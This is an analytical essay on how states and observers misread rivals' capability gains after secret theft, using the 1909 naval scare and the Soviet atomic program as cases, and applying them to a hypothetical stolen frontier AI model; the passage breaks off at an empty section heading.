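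Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause many such wars. A small invented example shows why. Two states divide something worth 100 in each of two years. A war in either year would give the winner everything not yet divided and reduce each side's payoff by 10. The observer has a 60% chance of winning this year, so its expected value from war now is 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110.

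If the observer's chance of winning will fall to 30% next year, the rival will concede only 20 that year, which is what the observer could expect from fighting then (0.3 × 100 − 10). The rival can still keep the peace by giving up at least 90 of this year's 100. But if the observer's chance will fall to 10%, next year's concession will be zero, and even all of this year's 100 will be worth less to the observer than war. A slower decline would give the rival more years in which to compensate the observer.

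A wrong forecast of a rival's trajectory is dangerous. An observer who treats a stolen model as the start of a lasting acceleration may expect to fall to 10% when the real figure is 30%, and attack when a bargain was possible. If the observer learns that the gain was stolen and will probably fade, it has a reason to wait, but some danger remains because the rival has a reason to use its advantage before it disappears.

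Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro asked in 2014 why a state would start a program that might provoke an attack. They argued that the threat of preventive war would often deter the state if its opponents could see the program clearly. The danger of such a war is greatest when the program would greatly change the balance of power and opponents cannot tell whether it exists. The weaker state may then start a program in secret, and the stronger one may attack over a program that does not exist. They applied the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which found no active nuclear weapons program. The theft of a powerful model would fit these conditions closely, since it could change a rival's capability quickly and leave little to observe beforehand.

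### The naval scare of 1908–1909

A few years before the First World War, British leaders saw an unexplained change in Germany's warship program and read it as a secret plan. The Royal Navy aimed to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two navies combined. Germany built its warships to a published timetable, and the British expected it to have at most 13 of the new dreadnought type by spring 1912, against 18 of their own. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (Seligmann, 2010) uses Admiralty files and private papers to trace how this forecast changed.

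British naval attachés in Berlin had toured the German shipyards for years and found them increasingly impressive. Heavy guns and their turrets took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty also watched the Krupp works at Essen, which were growing by about five acres a year. In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that Germany would soon be able to start eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty had recently estimated that Britain could start at most six.

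Krupp's expansion did not cause a panic by itself. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, later told the House of Commons that the Admiralty had known of it in the winter of 1907–8. He said that Germany's enlarged official program explained the expansion, and that nothing had suggested the Germans would build ahead of their timetable (Hansard, 1909).

Such signs appeared within months. In August 1908 the departing attaché, Philip Dumas, apparently reported that the Germans were starting ships early to give the yards work during a slump. Admiral Fisher, the head of the British navy, gave almost the same explanation in a letter that month. In October a Berlin newspaper reported that yards had received orders for two battleships of the 1909 program about six months early. The new attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and then learned that the builders were collecting materials.

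The Schichau yard in Danzig turned away both Heath and Trevor Dawson, an executive of the arms firm Vickers who gathered intelligence for the Admiralty. Dawson walked out on the ice in front of the yard and saw that work on a large battleship had already begun. He also reported that Krupp's half-year purchases of nickel, an ingredient of armor, about equaled what the main British arms firms together used in a year.

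The Admiralty now combined what it knew of German capacity with the evidence of secrecy. Officials reasoned that if the yards began ships early, they would also finish them early. They calculated that Germany could have 17 dreadnoughts by spring 1912, and perhaps 21. In January 1909 the Sea Lords, the officers on the Admiralty's governing board, signed a statement that the acceleration was real and let ministers know they would resign if the cabinet ignored it. McKenna had taken office advocating lower spending, but he too came to demand a large program.

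In March the government asked for four dreadnoughts, up from two in the previous year's budget, and provided for four more if needed. According to The Spectator (1909), McKenna admitted in the Commons that Britain no longer knew how fast the Germans were building. A cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, gives his estimate that Germany would complete 13 dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine, and possibly four more by April 1912. The opposition campaigned on the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait."

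McKenna announced in July that the government would complete the second four by March 1912 as well. According to The Spectator, he pointed out that Germany had laid down eleven large ships in three years to Britain's eight and had admitted to some acceleration.

The German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had made that admission in late March. He told the German parliament that his office had promised two contracts in the autumn of 1908 to get a better price. The yards would receive no money until parliament voted it, he said, and delivery was still due 36 months after 1 April 1909. If Schichau had started early, he said, it had done so to keep its workmen. Neither ship entered service early. Germany had only ten dreadnoughts by spring 1912, three fewer than the British had expected before the scare, and it did not reach 21 until after war broke out in 1914.

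British intelligence had therefore detected the early contracts correctly but misread what they meant. It had missed the causes of delay in German shipbuilding. Armor often arrived late from a supplier with a near-monopoly, and the German navy slowed construction with design changes and late inspections. A large ship still took 36 to 40 months to build. Dumas's ordinary explanation, that the shipyards needed the work, had reached London before the alarm began, but the Admiralty consistently preferred the most threatening interpretation.

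Discovering one small secret also made true statements harder to believe. Germany declared that it would not accelerate its program or have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. Hansard records that in August 1909 an MP asked the foreign secretary whether he still accepted that this declaration was made in good faith. Fisher thought Britain needed a large margin in case Germany was lying.

Some writers doubt that the scare was an honest mistake. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, published on the campaign website Arming All Sides, blames H. H. Mulliner, the head of a British arms firm that badly needed orders, who had spent three years warning officials about Krupp. It reports that the Commons approved the second four ships by 290 votes to 98. Seligmann's account is more convincing on the intelligence, because he shows that the Admiralty distrusted Mulliner, asked people with less to gain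 for confirmation and already knew most of what he told it. But Dawson also worked for an arms company that could profit from a larger navy.

The episode resembled a spiral. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* describes how Germans feared an imminent British attack while the British suspected secret German shipbuilding. Jervis calls the British view of German hostility half correct, because Germany did build its fleet as a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked how much their own navy threatened German trade and colonies. An observer can be partly right about a rival's aims and still misread a particular piece of evidence for them. The 1908 episode involved no theft, but an observer of a stolen AI model could make the same mistake by taking a limited secret for part of a much larger plan.

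### Is it prudent to assume the worst?

Some scholars would defend the Admiralty's caution. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never be certain of one another's intentions and must protect themselves against what others are able to do. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15), Sebastian Rosato examined the evidence that might reveal a state's intentions, including its domestic politics and behavior abroad, and judged it too unreliable to give other great powers much confidence. On this view, the observer gains little by working out whether the chance of hostility is 35% or 56%, because a mistake could be fatal and the rival's plans may change anyway.

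British officials said much the same in 1909. Gerald Spicer, a clerk at the Foreign Office, wrote that what mattered about German shipbuilding was "what they can do when the need arises," not what the Germans said about it. In a parliamentary debate the next year, a critic of the Admiralty agreed that nobody could know Germany's intentions but said that its capacity to build was knowable (Hansard, 1910). But the Admiralty had tried to measure that capacity and got it badly wrong. Judging a rival only by its capacity is not a safe alternative if the observer overestimates that as well.

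The strength of the argument for prudence depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose facing a hostile rival unprepared is four times as harmful as starting a needless arms race with a peaceful one. If preparation works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of hostility exceeds 20%, so the observer should prepare at 35%, 56% or 68%. But if the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. Mistaking a common kind of theft for a crash program then changes the decision, because it raises the estimate from 35% to 56%.

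Charles Glaser argues, against the pessimists, that uncertainty about a rival's motives does not by itself favor competition. A state that arms may frighten a rival that wants only security into arming too, and end up less safe than before. Cooperation can therefore protect a state better than competition, depending on the balance of offense and defense and on what the state knows about its rival. Jervis likewise criticizes leaders who believe they can always "play it safe" by adding weapons, because they consider the financial cost but overlook how the rival will react.

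Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that states can also learn something about one another's intentions. A peaceful state can make a concession that an aggressor would be unwilling to make, as when Mikhail Gorbachev announced large cuts to Soviet forces in 1988. Such a signal can lower another state's estimate of the probability of hostility enough to make cooperation worthwhile, though it does not prove that the state sending it is peaceful or will remain so. An AI program might send one by letting foreign inspectors examine its data centers and training records. A program that had stolen its model would find this difficult even if its plans were peaceful, because the inspectors might discover the theft.

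## Why the holder of a secretly acquired capability hides it, shows it or exaggerates it

Outsiders see mostly what a rival chooses to show them. A laboratory decides which models to release and what to say about them, and a government decides which weapons to display in parades. A rival that has stolen something can hide it, show it, or claim to have more than it took.

A government that displays a capability may deter its enemies and win prestige, but it also warns them to prepare and may reveal how it got the capability. Concealment protects the source and preserves surprise, but a capability can't deter enemies who don't know about it. Exaggeration can provide some of the deterrence of a large force without the need to build one, until somebody checks the claim.

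### When a secret is worth showing

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) study *clandestine capabilities*, which exploit a weakness in the enemy's defenses and may stop working once the enemy learns of them. For example, a way into a computer system can become useless as soon as the owner installs a fix. Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes have reason to reveal such capabilities, although most earlier scholars thought they had little. Whether they do depends on whether the holder has other ways of doing the same thing and how easily the rival could respond.

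In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast episode, Long explained the argument that a state can safely reveal a capability if it has several like it and the rival would need years to fix the weakness it exploits. The state should hide a capability that is unique and easy for the rival to counter. If only one of these conditions holds, the choice is harder and depends on estimates of how long a fix would take.

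*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes one American capability that was revealed and another that was hidden. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released recordings of Soviet air defense radio to prove that Moscow was lying. It could accept the risk because it had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States also had a program called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet command of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept the program secret.

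The choice also depends on timing. Long thinks a state fighting a major war will just use the capabilities it has. In a crisis, showing a secret capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then repair the weakness it exploits and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, sees more use for revealing capabilities in a crisis, for instance as a substitute for military action or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

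In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, until the Walker spy ring told Moscow. The Soviets then radically changed their submarine program, building longer-range missiles so the submarines could stay near home. The Americans took a while to work out exactly what had happened. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the capability and talked about it more openly, because they believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew the reason to.

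A state can also show what a weapon does without showing how it works. Green and Long report that in the 1980s American officials apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks such partial disclosure is often the best course. He also recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas in plain view on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. This made the Soviet ships look more powerful, although Luttwak judged them inferior.

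### Why a strong state may act weak

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) begins with China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 Chinese leaders wanted to keep American troops away from their border. If China had shown its army, the Americans might have stopped, but they might also have bombed it or sent more troops. China instead moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in secret. American commanders thought there were at most about 70,000, attacked on 24 November, and suffered a crushing defeat.

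In Slantchev's model, a state that knows its own strength demands a share of a disputed good. Its opponent can accept the demand or fight, and can spend resources preparing before it fights. Preparing is worthwhile only against a strong enemy. If a strong state makes a high demand, it reveals its strength. It gets a better deal if the opponent accepts, but faces a prepared enemy if the opponent refuses. A modest demand gets it a smaller share but leaves the opponent unprepared if they fight.

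Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100 and a war costs each side 5. An unprepared observer would lose to a strong rival 80% of the time and to a weak one 40% of the time. Preparing costs 20 and lowers these chances to 50% and 30%. Before counting that cost, preparing reduces the observer's expected loss by 30 against a strong rival but only 10 against a weak one, so it is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50% likely to be strong.

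In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behavior, a strong rival can demand 75 and run a one-in-three risk of war, or demand 65 and get it. Both choices are worth 65 on average, so the rival sometimes makes one demand and sometimes the other. If the observer starts out 60% sure that the rival is strong, a strong rival demands 65 two times in three. An observer who sees a demand for 65 should lower that 60% only to 50%.

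| Change to the example | How often a strong rival acts weak | Observer's probability of strength after a modest demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 50% |
| Preparing costs 16 instead of 20 | 29% | 30% |
| The observer starts at 80% instead of 60% | 25% | 50% |
| A strong rival beats an unprepared observer 90% of the time instead of 80% | 33% | 33% |

A strong rival hides its strength more often when preparing is expensive for the observer, and less often when the observer already suspects the truth. The result in the last row surprised Slantchev. When the observer has more to lose, surprise is worth more to the rival, but the rival attempts it less often because the observer will prepare on a weaker suspicion.

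Slantchev's model is about a state that makes demands under threat of war, and a laboratory with a stolen AI model may be demanding nothing. But he thinks the same logic applies wherever a threat could provoke a response that makes the threat less effective. An observer who has seen no jump in a rival's capabilities should be cautious about concluding that there hasn't been one.

### Protecting the source

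A thief that displays a stolen capability may also lead the victim to the spy or the breach. How much this matters depends on what the source can still provide. A spy who has handed over everything and left the program is worth little to the thief, apart from any loyalty it feels toward him, but a spy who can still copy next year's designs may be worth more than the weapon.

The thief may even have to keep the secret from its own scientists. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic project, received reports from spies in the American one but could not tell his colleagues where the information came from. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which draws on the historian David Holloway, he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did their own work on them. Many people in the project did not know about the theft,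 so they could have honestly described its progress to an outsider without mentioning it.

A thief that hides its capability does not control every way the theft could be discovered. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs came under suspicion through old Soviet messages that American codebreakers had partly read. An internal memorandum from the American codebreaking agency of the time, AFSA (1950), dates his identification to August 1949, before Washington announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. When a British court convicted him the next year, TASS, the official Soviet news agency, denied that the Soviet government had ever heard of him (Ashburton Guardian, *Klaus Fuchs*, 1950).

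### The test Moscow did not announce

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified American documents on the test, writes that Soviet leaders wanted to keep it secret so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear work. The Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so an announcement in 1949 would have provoked the Americans years before Moscow had enough bombs to deter them.

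The Soviet test stayed secret for 25 days. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific, and on 23 September President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. He did not say how he knew. When his government announced another Soviet test two years later, Short (1951), the president's press secretary, again declined to give details on security grounds. Washington faced the same trade-off, since it wanted the world to know about the Soviet bomb without helping Moscow hide the next test. This secrecy only partly worked, because Soviet spies at the British Embassy found out how the Americans had detected the first test.

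Two days after Truman's announcement, TASS replied with a statement, which the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* gives in translation. TASS said that large construction projects across the Soviet Union needed heavy blasting, which might have attracted attention abroad. It did not admit to a test. It added that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had declared in November 1947 that the secret of the atomic bomb was no longer a secret. TASS now explained that he had meant the Soviet Union already had the weapon.

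So the statement hid a real test and claimed an earlier bomb that had not existed. This made some sense once the secret was out. If the Americans believed that the Soviet Union had had the bomb for two years without disaster, they had less reason to rush, and they might also suppose that Moscow had a stockpile. Papers Past's *Russia and the Atomic Bomb* records that TASS also said there was no ground for alarm and that the Soviet government still favored a ban on atomic weapons.

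Few people outside the Soviet bloc believed TASS's cover story. Officials in Washington doubted that the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1947 without testing it, and said that American instruments would have detected an earlier test. British commentators pointed out that a country that could use atomic energy for blasting could also make an atomic bomb, so the story did not hide the Soviet capability. But people who disbelieved TASS could still misjudge how the Soviets had built the bomb. The CIA's *Foreign Radio Reactions to the President's Statement About an Atomic Explosion*, a summary of broadcasts from that week, found wide agreement that the bomb was real, with most of the credit going to German scientists working for Moscow. The theft stayed secret for a few more months after the test was exposed.

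### Bombers on parade

The Soviet Union, by contrast, showed its first long-range bomber in public. In 1944 three American B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan, and the Soviet government interned them. Engineers took one apart and copied it, and in August 1947 three of the copies, called the Tu-4, flew over Moscow at an air show.

The three bombers overhead proved only that the Soviet Union possessed B-29s, since Western observers could at first suppose that these were the three original aircraft. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger plane built around many of the same parts, and it was clear that Soviet factories were making their own B-29s.

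Both considerations above favored showing the Tu-4 openly. Moscow had no spy to protect, since the Americans knew where their aircraft had gone, and the bomber would work just as well after the parade. Observers correctly concluded that it was a copy, but two years later they overestimated the Soviet ability to use it for atomic attacks. In October 1949 American Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could already use Tu-4s to drop atomic weapons on the northwestern United States and return, and could reach targets farther east on one-way missions. Burr comments that this estimate had little to do with the actual situation, because there were hardly any bombs for the aircraft to carry.

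The Soviet air show of July 1955 is the best-known case of exaggeration by display. As the story is usually told, ten new M-4 jet bombers flew past the crowd, turned around out of sight, and came back with eight more, so foreign attachés counted 28. The Soviet Union had only recently begun to build the M-4, so a count of 28 suggested rapid production. American analysts soon forecast that it would have several hundred heavy bombers within a few years, and critics of the Eisenhower administration warned of a "bomber gap." The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in 1960.

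The parade was only one reason for the American overestimate. Analysts also had to guess how fast the Moscow factory could work, and they assumed that the Soviet government wanted as many heavy bombers as it could build. From 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the pictures showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. By then Congress had voted extra money for B-52s, so if Soviet leaders had hoped to narrow the American lead by appearing stronger, they had helped to widen it instead.

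### Missiles that did not exist

Soviet leaders made bolder claims about missiles, which were harder to count. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, asked the British government how it would like to be attacked by a country whose missiles could reach Britain. NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an American analyst's memoir, points out that the missile then in service could not reach England and that the Soviets had not yet test-fired the one that could. A British intelligence officer later told the analyst that two of the four bomber squadrons in the area had gone home at once because of the threat. His account is second-hand and was given years after the event, and American financial pressure did much more to end the British operation.

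The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, a few weeks later. Nikita Khrushchev then made claims that went far beyond these successes. Early in 1959 he said that mass production of intercontinental missiles was under way, and in November he said that one factory had produced 250 rockets in a year. The Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers from which such missiles could reach the United States. A team of American analysts concluded in April 1960 that it had a single operational site.

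Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush argued in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966) that Khrushchev deliberately exaggerated Soviet missile strength to press the West for concessions, above all over Berlin. Successful tests made his claims plausible. Anyone could hear Sputnik's radio signal, and a country that could put a satellite into orbit could presumably build more rockets. Khrushchev invited observers to infer large-scale production from a real technical success.

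Khrushchev was also telling some of his audience what they already believed. According to the NSA memoir, American Air Force intelligence already thought the Soviet Union had a large number of missile sites. Analysts had little hard evidence, and Khrushchev's statements seemed to confirm the fear. The claims kept some of their force until American reconnaissance improved in 1961. By then the United States had accelerated its own missile programs and was well ahead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* notes that a state may disclose a capability to make competitors waste money on defenses against something they only partly understand, but in this case the United States spent its money on missiles.

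### What a thief might do with a stolen model

There is no public record of how the holder of a stolen frontier model behaved, so an observer has to reason from theory and older cases. Stolen weights are not clandestine in Green and Long's sense, because they still work after the victim learns of the theft. The thief's access to the victim's network is clandestine, because the victim could close it within days of learning about it. A thief that still has access therefore has a strong reason to hide what it has taken. Once it loses access, it has less to protect, although it may still fear sanctions or losing its chip supply.

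The thief is safest using the model only internally, to help its own researchers or to find flaws in other countries' software. Outsiders cannot test the model, so they see no jump in capability. This suits an intelligence service better than a company, which needs customers and investors and cannot attract them with a secret model.

A company could instead release weakened versions of the stolen model. In the earlier forecasting example, a rival at 80 would have reached 90 through its own work but stole a model at 115. It could use that one theft for three years of releases, performing at 95 in the first year, 105 in the second and the full 115 in the third. Its own research would have reached 90, 100 and 110. Outsiders would see one good year followed by two normal ones. They would underestimate the model it held at first and overestimate its research throughout, and they would never see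 a jump large enough to make them ask about theft.

Publishing the weights is the riskiest way for a thief to show its capability, because the victim could compare them with its own. An open-weight release is therefore some evidence against simple copying. If laboratories that did their own work publish their weights half the time, and thieves one time in ten, a release would lower the 57% probability of theft in the earlier example to about 21%. But a thief that expects observers to reason this way could retrain the model to disguise its origin before publishing it, much as a strong state in Slantchev's model copies the behavior of a weak one. A release becomes weaker evidence as more thieves do this.

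A thief that releases a strong model needs to explain how it built it. It might claim to have found an unusually cheap training method, which would flatter its engineers and explain how it managed without enough chips. Outsiders can test the model but can't check what it cost to train, as the 2025 dispute over DeepSeek's cost figures showed, though that dispute is not evidence that DeepSeek stole a model. Khrushchev used the real success of Sputnik to make false claims about missile production believable, and the thief would use a real model to do the same for an imaginary research program. An observer could ask the thief to train a second model by the same method under outside supervision, which would be much harder to pass than another benchmark.

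Interviews with the laboratory's staff would be less reliable. Engineers would probably notice if they were handling a complete set of foreign weights, but stolen training methods could reach them as good suggestions from a well-informed manager, which is how Kurchatov's physicists received stolen information. The engineers could then explain in detail how they had made the methods work, and believe that the methods were their own.

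## The Soviet atomic program before and after the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, 1949–1953

The first Soviet atomic bomb is the closest historical match for an AI program that advances through hidden theft. The United States detected the test in September 1949, years earlier than most American analysts had expected. The president and the public did not learn until February 1950 that Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow the design. American officials therefore judged the Soviet program twice within a few months, before and after learning of the most important theft.

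### How analysts dated the first bomb

In July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that a Soviet bomb was remotely possible by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. In the same memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), he estimated that the Soviet Union could have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950.

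This forecast was worse than an earlier one. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), American analysts in October 1946 expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. They repeated the July 1948 dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

The analysts had almost no direct evidence about the Soviet program. A War Department summary from spring 1947, quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*, described the scope of Soviet atomic research as "entirely veiled by the iron curtain." The analysts therefore relied on the American timetable and the Soviet supply of uranium, both of which they thought they understood.

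In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb. But the first Soviet reactor had started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and the Soviets tested a bomb 32 months later. With the right starting date, the analysts could have used the American timetable to predict the test to within a few weeks.

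Analysts also misjudged the Soviet uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, while the Soviet Union often used ore that was only 1 or 2% uranium. Analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and trusted these figures more than their spies. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow.

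The calcium could have supported production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the roughly 2,700 tons that analysts thought the Soviet Union had in stocks and reserves would have run out in less than four years. The analysts concluded that the Soviets could not sustain such a large project, rather than that their own estimate of the ore was too low. Since 1946, Soviet miners had been working deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

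R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, explained the next estimate to his superiors in July 1949. He wrote that military planners put a premium on "being safe," so the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. Even so, they put the earliest feasible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950. They had good evidence that the Soviets were making heavy water, one of the materials that can control a reactor, but had heard no rumors of reactor-grade graphite, the alternative. The Soviets used graphite in the reactor that made plutonium for their first bomb. The analysts also expected the Soviets to exhaust the uranium deposits of Saxony, in eastern Germany, in about a year, but mining there continued until 1990.

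Fuchs did not cause these mistakes. According to Steury, the analysts had considered espionage but judged that the shortage of good ore canceled any advantage from it. They made no allowance in their timetable for stolen designs, captured German scientists, what the Americans had published after the war, or the knowledge that a bomb would work. An observer who trusts a low estimate of a rival's chip supply could likewise assume that the rival has too few chips to benefit from stealing an AI model.

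### Who suspected a spy

Western governments had known since 1945 that the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. That September, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had handed over samples of uranium. But the governments did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a much better-placed physicist, had supplied the design of the bomb.

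American codebreakers had already identified Fuchs when Truman announced the Soviet test, and the FBI and the British security service investigated him that autumn. Very few officials knew about the decoded Soviet messages that pointed to him, and the CIA did not join the codebreakers' work as a partner until about 1952. The CIA analysts who had to explain the Soviet test therefore lacked the best clue to it.

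Fuchs's colleagues did not suspect him. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the FBI that the arrest completely surprised him and that Fuchs had known as much secret information as anyone, so he had little need to ask questions. When Fuchs visited the United States again in November 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear program, cleared him 16 days after a British office asked it to. The FBI found no record that the AEC had asked for a check on him.

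### Explaining the test without Fuchs

On 29 September 1949, six days after Truman's announcement, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" to estimate Soviet progress. He blamed reliance on prewar geology. Truman first guessed that German scientists in Russia had built the bomb, according to the diary of the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. German specialists helped the Soviet Union make uranium metal but did not design the weapon.

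Other officials took the test as proof of Soviet ability and asked what would come next. Physicists had discussed a hydrogen bomb, or "Super," since 1942. It would fuse light atoms and might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reproduces a written exchange from about November 1949 between two AEC commissioners, Lewis Strauss and Henry Smyth. Strauss asked whether "Russian success thus far" made it reasonable to presume that the Soviets could build a Super, and whether they might try. Smyth answered yes to both. When Strauss asked whether the United States could then safely go without one, Smyth wrote that he did not know.

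Hidden theft undermines the inference behind Strauss's first question. The Soviets had tested a copy of a bomb that the Americans had already built. Their success showed that they could produce plutonium and assemble a complicated device, but it was weaker evidence that their physicists could invent a weapon that nobody yet knew how to make.

Strauss wanted the hydrogen bomb because he thought the United States should be as well armed as any possible enemy, a reason that did not depend on overrating the Soviets. On 25 November, in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he asked for work on the bomb at the highest priority and put its chance of success at better than even. Two days earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to have it.

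The AEC's scientific advisory committee, under Robert Oppenheimer, recommended in October that the United States not develop the Super. Its members doubted that the bomb was a good use of scarce materials and thought using it would mean slaughtering civilians. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce it outright. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to do the same, and thought American instruments would probably detect a test by any country that cheated.

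The Soviet test alarmed some officials in Washington less than others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* notes that the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, kept trimming the military budget afterwards.

### The arrest and the order of March 1950

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the AEC would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). His letter to Lilienthal the same day was narrower. According to Nonproarchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), Truman told the AEC to find out whether such a weapon was technically feasible, and left the AEC and the Defense Department to settle the scale and pace of the work. Fuchs had signed a confession in London four days before the announcement, but Truman did not hear of it until the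 beginning of February. The police arrested Fuchs on 2 February.

The news could have reassured American officials, because it explained the early Soviet test without assuming that Soviet physicists were exceptional. But Fuchs had also attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, so the Soviets might have had a head start on that weapon too.

Fuchs's arrest could lower an American official's opinion of Soviet physicists while raising the official's estimate of how much stolen information was helping them. An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose that in January the official thinks there is a 60% chance that Soviet physicists are exceptional. Exceptional physicists have a 50% chance of building a hydrogen bomb within five years, and ordinary ones have a 10% chance, so the overall chance is 34%. If the arrest lowers the official's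 confidence that the physicists are exceptional to 40%, the overall chance falls to 26%. But if the official also believes that Fuchs's information raises the two groups' chances to 70% and 40%, the overall chance rises to 52%. The discovery of the theft should therefore have calmed or frightened American officials depending on how useful Fuchs's hydrogen bomb material was.

Military officials assumed that Fuchs's information was worth a great deal to the Soviet Union. On 16 February 1950, Brigadier General Herbert Loper, who served on the committee that linked the Defense Department to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), wrote a memorandum on the maximum Soviet capability for atomic warfare. *Atomic Shield* (1969), the AEC's official history, reports that he thought the Soviet stockpile might equal or exceed the American one and that a Soviet hydrogen bomb might already be in production.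 Loper was setting an upper limit, not giving the most probable figure, but officials used his estimate to argue for action. The United States then had about 200 bombs, and the Soviet Union, by later counts, had a handful at most.

The Joint Chiefs and Johnson asked Truman for an all-out hydrogen bomb program. The State Department's published record, *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, includes a report to the president from a National Security Council committee in the second week of March. On 10 March Truman accepted the committee's advice and secretly ordered preparations to produce hydrogen bombs in quantity, although nobody yet knew whether one would work. Most of the staff at Los Alamos worked a six-day week until the end of 1951. In May the AEC decided to build two new reactors to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the bomb would need.

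American investigators first questioned Fuchs on 20 May, ten weeks after Truman gave the order. The FBI interviewed him in London and learned essentially what he had already told the British.

The fear persisted in 1952, when the acting defense secretary, William Foster, argued for a still larger American program. In his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense (Foster)*, he wrote that the United States had to assume that the Russians might have made as much progress as it had. He attached a paper in which the three secretaries of the armed services referred to Fuchs.

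### How much did Fuchs cause?

Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, leave open whether the Fuchs case affected Truman's decision of 31 January but say it definitely influenced the March order. They quote Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for the weapon, as saying that Fuchs had an important influence on the decision to proceed. Loper's memorandum and the short interval between the arrest and the order support their claim about March.

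The order also had other causes. The Joint Chiefs and Strauss had made their demands in November, when hardly anyone in Washington had heard of Fuchs. A memorandum to Truman in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* reports that members of Congress had returned from the laboratories enthusiastic about an immediate program, and that several scientists had become "missionaries" for it. On 31 January Truman also ordered a general review of American strategy, and according to the resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, he already asked his officials to consider a "possible thermonuclear bomb capability" in the Soviet Union. His letter to Lilienthal had left the size of the program open, so a further decision was bound to come.

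The Fuchs case therefore probably made the order earlier and larger, but did not turn the government toward the hydrogen bomb. The timing mattered because, within months, new calculations showed that the bomb Truman had told the AEC to prepare for would not work. Bethe believed that physicists could have done those calculations earlier, since the data were available. If the decision on production had waited until the end of 1950, officials would have had no workable design.

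### What the hydrogen bomb secrets were worth

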